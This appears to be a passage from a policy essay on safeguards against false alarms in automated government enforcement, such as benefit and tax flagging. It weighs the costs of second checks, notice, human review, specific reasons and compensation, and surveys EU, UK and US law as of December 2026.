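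The Court accepted the existing procedure partly because the decision to end benefits depended mainly on doctors' written reports, which it considered reliable, and because anyone who won an appeal received back pay. It also noted that disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on financial need. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) it had required a hearing before an agency stopped welfare payments, because those families had almost nothing else to live on. A flight booking is much weaker evidence than a medical report, so the same test supports more protection for a family that an automated match has flagged.

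### A second check before contact

A second check that the person never notices reduces false alarms but misses some violations. Suppose an agency has 1,000 flags, 400 of them correct. It checks each flag against another source for $10, which clears 80 percent of the compliant people and wrongly clears 5 percent of the violators. The agency then contacts 120 compliant people instead of 600, and its hit rate rises from 40 to 76 percent. With the earlier values of $200 for the burden, $40 for a follow-up check and $1,000 for a violation, the second check prevents about $115,000 of costs. It costs $10,000 to run, and the 20 violations it misses cost another $20,000.

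The second source has to be independent of the first. If half of the false alarms come from an error both sources share, the check clears only 240 compliant people and the hit rate reaches 51 percent. A second model trained on the same past audits would probably repeat many of the first's mistakes. Payroll records were useful to HMRC because an employer has no connection with an airline's booking system.

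### Notice and time to answer

Notifying people before sanctioning them reduces wrongful sanctions, because they may have a fact that the records lack. For example, EU farmers can correct a claim after satellite monitoring flags it. Notice doesn't reduce the number of people an agency troubles, though.

The drawback is that violators also get the extra time. The Court worried that if disability payments continued until a hearing, most recipients would ask for one. Suppose a month's notice costs $250 in benefits per person and the agency later recovers 40 percent of what it paid to ineligible people, for a net loss of $150 on each. If 95 percent of 1,000 flags are correct, notice costs $142,500 and protects 50 eligible people, or $2,850 each. If 50 percent are correct, it costs $150 per eligible person, and if 20 percent are, less than $40. Notice is therefore worth most when flags are often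 wrong, as they are when cheap detection has led an agency to open more doubtful cases.

Some violators would use the time to disappear, as in the VAT fraud described earlier. In such cases the agency can hold a refund while it checks, as long as it gives a reason immediately and decides quickly.

Notice also fails if it never arrives or if the person takes it for a scam. Before an agency treats silence as guilt, it should find out whether the person read the notice, for example by contacting them another way, which software can do cheaply.

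### Does a human reviewer catch the machine's mistakes?

The evidence on human review is mixed. In Poland, software sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Job-centre clerks could change the result, but did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to research by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. Clerks had little time, and some feared having to justify a change to their superiors.

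Reviewers did better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. For a time, a software fault caused some wrong scores to be shown. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores, even though overriding a score could require a supervisor's approval. Staff could judge a case without the score because they also had the caller's account and the family's records.

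*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. Most of these were laboratory tasks, so they are weaker evidence about a caseworker who can telephone the person concerned. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 such policies. Green concluded that people generally can't do what these policies expect, and that requiring oversight can make a faulty tool look acceptable.

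The value of human review depends on how many errors reviewers catch. Suppose 400 of 1,000 flags are wrong and each review costs $10. If reviewers override 1 percent of flags, as in Poland, they spare at most ten wrongly flagged people, at a cost of at least $1,000 each. If they catch 60 percent of the errors, they spare 240 people at about $42 each. An agency can measure the share of errors its reviewers catch by adding flags it knows are wrong to their queue.

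*Keeping Humans in the Loop*, by the National Taxpayers Union, an American taxpayer group, calls for human review before any enforcement action. That is a sound rule for serious sanctions, but the reviewer needs evidence that the software did not select. Where an AI agent summarizes a taxpayer's reply, the test for contestability is whether the agency keeps the summary, the inputs and the version of the tool, so that the taxpayer can later ask what the summary left out. Storing these records costs very little. The agency should also give the reviewer the original pages, and could run a separate program to search them for anything the summary omits.

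### Saying why

A vague notice makes it hard for honest people to defend themselves. The IRS typically sends several million "math error" notices a year, which correct apparent mistakes on a return and add tax immediately. Taxpayers can ordinarily go to the Tax Court before paying, but after a math error notice they generally lose that option if they don't ask the IRS to cancel the change within 60 days. *A Win for Taxpayers* (2025), from the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS, reports that some notices listed several possible errors without indicating which one applied, and that some omitted the deadline.

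The IRS MATH Act, signed on 1 December 2025, changed this when it took effect on 1 December 2026 (Greenberg Traurig, *IRS Math and Taxpayer Help Act Aims to Modernize IRS Error Notices*, 2025). Notices must now identify the error and the line of the return, explain the change and give the exact deadline for objecting. Within 18 months, the IRS must also test sending notices by certified or registered mail and report to Congress (RSM, *IRS must help taxpayers understand adjustments with new math error notice requirements*, 2025).

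The reform costs little per notice because the software that makes the change already has the line number. In the earlier example, 1,000 honest people each receive a mistaken demand for $500. If a clearer notice cut the share who don't reply from 40 to 30 percent, it would save them $50,000 in total.

Disclosure can also help violators. In the tax model described earlier, firms that know the audit cutoff report exactly that figure. An agency can avoid most of this problem by disclosing the facts of a case and keeping the selection rule secret. If it sends the plumber a letter quoting $72,000 of card payments, he learns what to explain but not how large a gap he could get away with. Letters to many clients of the same adviser would still reveal something about the rule.

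### Leaving cleared people alone

Once a check has cleared someone, the same flag is weaker evidence against them. Suppose a flagged person has a 20 percent chance of being in violation, and a check finds 90 percent of violations. After a clean result, the chance falls to about 2.4 percent. If the plumber in a remote area triggers the same flag next year because he still drives long distances, the agency should leave the case closed. To reach a 20 percent threshold again, the agency would need new evidence that a violator is ten times as likely to produce as a compliant person.

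The limit on repeat checks should be weaker if the check is poor. A check that finds only half of all violations leaves an 11 percent chance of a violation after a clean result, and new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 would justify another check. The calculation also assumes that people keep behaving as they did, but some will cheat once they think they are safe. The limit should therefore block repeated flags for the same reason but still allow random selection.

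US law has a mild version of this limit. The IRS may inspect a taxpayer's books only once for each tax year unless it gives written notice that another inspection is necessary. If it examined the same items in either of the two previous years and changed nothing, the taxpayer can ask it to consider dropping the new audit. The taxpayer has to know to ask, although software could apply the rule before anyone sends a letter.

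### Caps that rise with the hit rate

A weekly cap on new cases, like HMRC's, limits how many people a faulty process can harm before results arrive. The agency can raise the cap when results show that its weakest cases clear the case threshold.

A few dozen results are not enough to judge whether a process meets a minimum hit rate. Suppose the minimum is 20 percent and a batch of 50 cases contains five violations. The true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 22 percent, so the agency can't tell whether to continue. With 20 violations in 200 cases, the range is 6 to 15 percent, all below the minimum, and the agency should stop or change the process.

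Managers can get around a cap by counting unanswered letters as violations or by choosing easy cases that involve small sums. A successful programme also deters violations, which lowers its hit rate. The agency therefore needs verified outcomes from finished cases and a threshold that accounts for the value of deterrence. Even a good cap delays a sound programme, and money lost to violations such as refund fraud during the delay may never be recovered.

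### Paying people for false alarms

Safeguards never prevent every error, so some economists have looked at payments instead. One source of error, according to Schwartz's encyclopedia article *Legal Error* (1998), is that negligence law requires people to take the right amount of care without specifying what that is, so a judge or jury has to work it out. Png (1986), in *Optimal Subsidies and Damages in the Presence of Judicial Error*, studied people who decide whether to take up an activity and then how carefully to do it. Courts weaken the reward for care both when they hold careful people liable and when they clear careless ones. Higher damages restore that reward, but they make the activity less attractive to careful people, who sometimes lose in court too. Png proposes raising damages and paying a subsidy to everyone who takes up the activity.

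Kaplow's model of sanctions can show how this works. In the earlier example at full coverage, violators should face an expected cost of $600 and compliant people should face none. With the evidence threshold at 1.83, the agency can achieve this by setting a fine of about $1,120 and paying $38 to everyone who acts. Compliant people expect to lose $38 to wrongful fines, which the payment offsets. Violators expect to pay $638 in fines, for a net cost of $600, since they also receive the $38 because the agency can't tell the two groups apart beforehand.

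A threshold of 1, a fine of about $880 and a payment of $140 would give the same incentives, but the agency would wrongly fine about 790 people instead of 170. The subsidy prevents chilling, but it doesn't undo the injustice of a wrongful fine, because a person wrongly fined $880 gets back only $140. That is a reason to keep the strict threshold as well.

The practical objections are serious. The agency has to know its error rates to set the payment, and some people would take up the activity only to get paid. A government would also find it hard to justify paying every importer of a product that smugglers like.

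A simpler scheme pays only people whom a check has cleared. If the agency paid each of them $200 from its own budget, the burden *k* would appear in its accounts. With $40 checks and $1,000 violations, an agency that cared only about its budget would then open a case when the chance of a violation reached 20 percent, instead of 4 percent. But it would pay evaders whom its auditors missed, and auditors might look for a trivial error to avoid a payout. A high payment could tempt people to file odd but honest returns in order to be checked. Money may not repair the relationship either, since in the experiment described earlier an apology helped and a reward did not.

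Existing schemes are much narrower. US taxpayers who win against the IRS can recover reasonable costs only if the agency's position was not "substantially justified" and, for individuals, their net worth is no more than $2 million. They can recover only costs incurred from a formal stage onward, such as from the date of the letter that proposes extra tax and offers an appeal. Someone who spends 80 hours on an audit that ends without a change to their tax gets nothing. Australian federal agencies can compensate people for defective administration but don't have to.

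### What the law requires in December 2026

| Rule | When it applies | What it gives the person |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Listed uses of AI, from 2 December 2027 | A tested system, human oversight and an explanation of some decisions |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions made only by automated means, with serious effects | Human review and a chance to contest, with exceptions |
| US federal policy on high-impact AI | AI that agencies treat as high-impact | Human review and appeal, but no right to sue under the policy |
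| US math error law | Every such notice, whatever the technology | A specific reason and a date by which to object |

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include tools that decide who is eligible for essential public benefits and several kinds of police tool. Under Recital 59 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), tools for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems. A model that selects tax returns for audit will therefore usually escape these duties, while one that flags benefit claimants usually won't, even if both lead to a demand for the same amount of money.

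The European Commission's help desk for the Act adds that customs tools that assess consignments normally fall outside the law enforcement category, even when they use an importer's record of past irregularities. Some tools that only sort or tag documents are also exempt. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), suppliers assess for themselves whether their systems qualify for these exemptions. But a document tool that summarizes a person's defence can decide the case in practice.

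The duties for these listed uses also do not apply until December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since July, postponed them, partly because technical standards were not ready. High-risk AI built into regulated products has until August 2028 to comply, and systems intended for public authorities that are already in use before the rules apply have until August 2030.

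Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives people a right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. National law can authorize exceptions with suitable safeguards, and the GDPR's preamble gives the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as an example. An agency can also avoid the article by having an official make the final decision. But in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily, and that reasoning could extend to a risk score that officials almost never override. Britain loosened its version in 2025 and now generally permits automated decisions if people can get human intervention and contest the result.

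In the United States, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, covers AI that agencies use to carry out enforcement actions. An agency must stop using a high-impact system if it cannot properly reduce the system's risks. According to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, agencies had a year to adopt seven practices, including testing before use, continued monitoring and a consistent route of appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these practices but must publish the waiver. Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* says that people harmed by high-impact decisions should get timely human review. OMB's memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a taxpayer can't enforce it in court.

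The value of safeguards such as independent review depends heavily on which systems agencies label high-impact. FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows* found that only one of 16 IRS uses of AI in information technology, a tool for checking cloud software, had that label. A search of the agency's published list for "enforcement" returned nothing. The IRS manual requires an independent review of every high-impact use, but GAO found that the agency's inventory had left out several AI tools contracted to help build criminal cases.

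Rules that apply only to AI also don't cover simple data matching, which caused most of the harm in Britain, Michigan and Australia. The Australian tax office says it doesn't use AI to make compliance decisions (Santhebennur, 2026, *ATO denies using AI for taxpayer obligations*). In 2024–25 it still issued more than 84,000 notices that can make company directors personally liable for their firms' unpaid tax or pension contributions. Members of parliament have questioned it about alleged data-matching errors in letters on pension contributions. The American math error law is better in this respect because it protects people from mistaken notices, whatever produced them.

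### The case against more safeguards

Safeguards can cost more than the errors they prevent. Suppose an agency holds a $2,000 hearing for each of 10,000 flagged people, and 5 percent of them would otherwise be wrongly sanctioned. If the hearings prevent half of these errors, the agency spends $20 million to protect 250 people, or $80,000 per person. The Court in *Mathews* reasoned that because a welfare programme has limited funds, money spent on protecting people who are probably ineligible may come "out of the pockets of the deserving".

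Delay can also prevent enforcement altogether. Slow double reviews, for example, left the IRS too little time to audit the partnerships it had written to. Violators gain most from such delays because they can move money, forge invoices or simply wait. AI may add to the delays by drafting a plausible objection for every flagged person, honest or not, with little effort or expense on their part.

These objections are strongest against slow safeguards that apply to every case, such as hearings. They are much weaker against checking records or giving a specific reason in a letter, which cost a few dollars or less and often save the agency work.

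### Where safeguards could be lighter

An agency can relax some safeguards when a sanction is small and easy to reverse. Suppose software imposes a $25 charge for a late form, 5 percent of the charges are wrong, and correcting one takes $10 of a person's time. A human review that caught half of the mistakes would prevent about 88 cents of harm per charge, so it isn't worth doing if it costs $10. The agency can drop both the advance notice and the human review. It should still give a specific reason for each charge and a quick way to cancel it, because without them mistakes would go uncorrected.

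Software can also grant relief without waiting for a request. The IRS used to cancel some first penalties for people who asked. In July 2026 it announced an automatic exemption for taxpayers who usually file and pay on time (Cohn, 2026, *IRS streamlines penalty relief, replacing First Time Abate*). The waivers were due to begin that summer (Broderick, 2026, *IRS rolls out new automatic penalty relief program for eligible taxpayers*). This helps people who would not have known to ask, though it also spares some who were late through carelessness.

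Whether a sanction is small depends on the person and on how often it recurs. Twenty $25 charges add up to $500, and a month without benefits can cause a family to lose its home even if the agency later repays every dollar. The lighter procedure should therefore end once a person's total sanctions pass a fixed limit, and should never apply to money that people need for rent or food.
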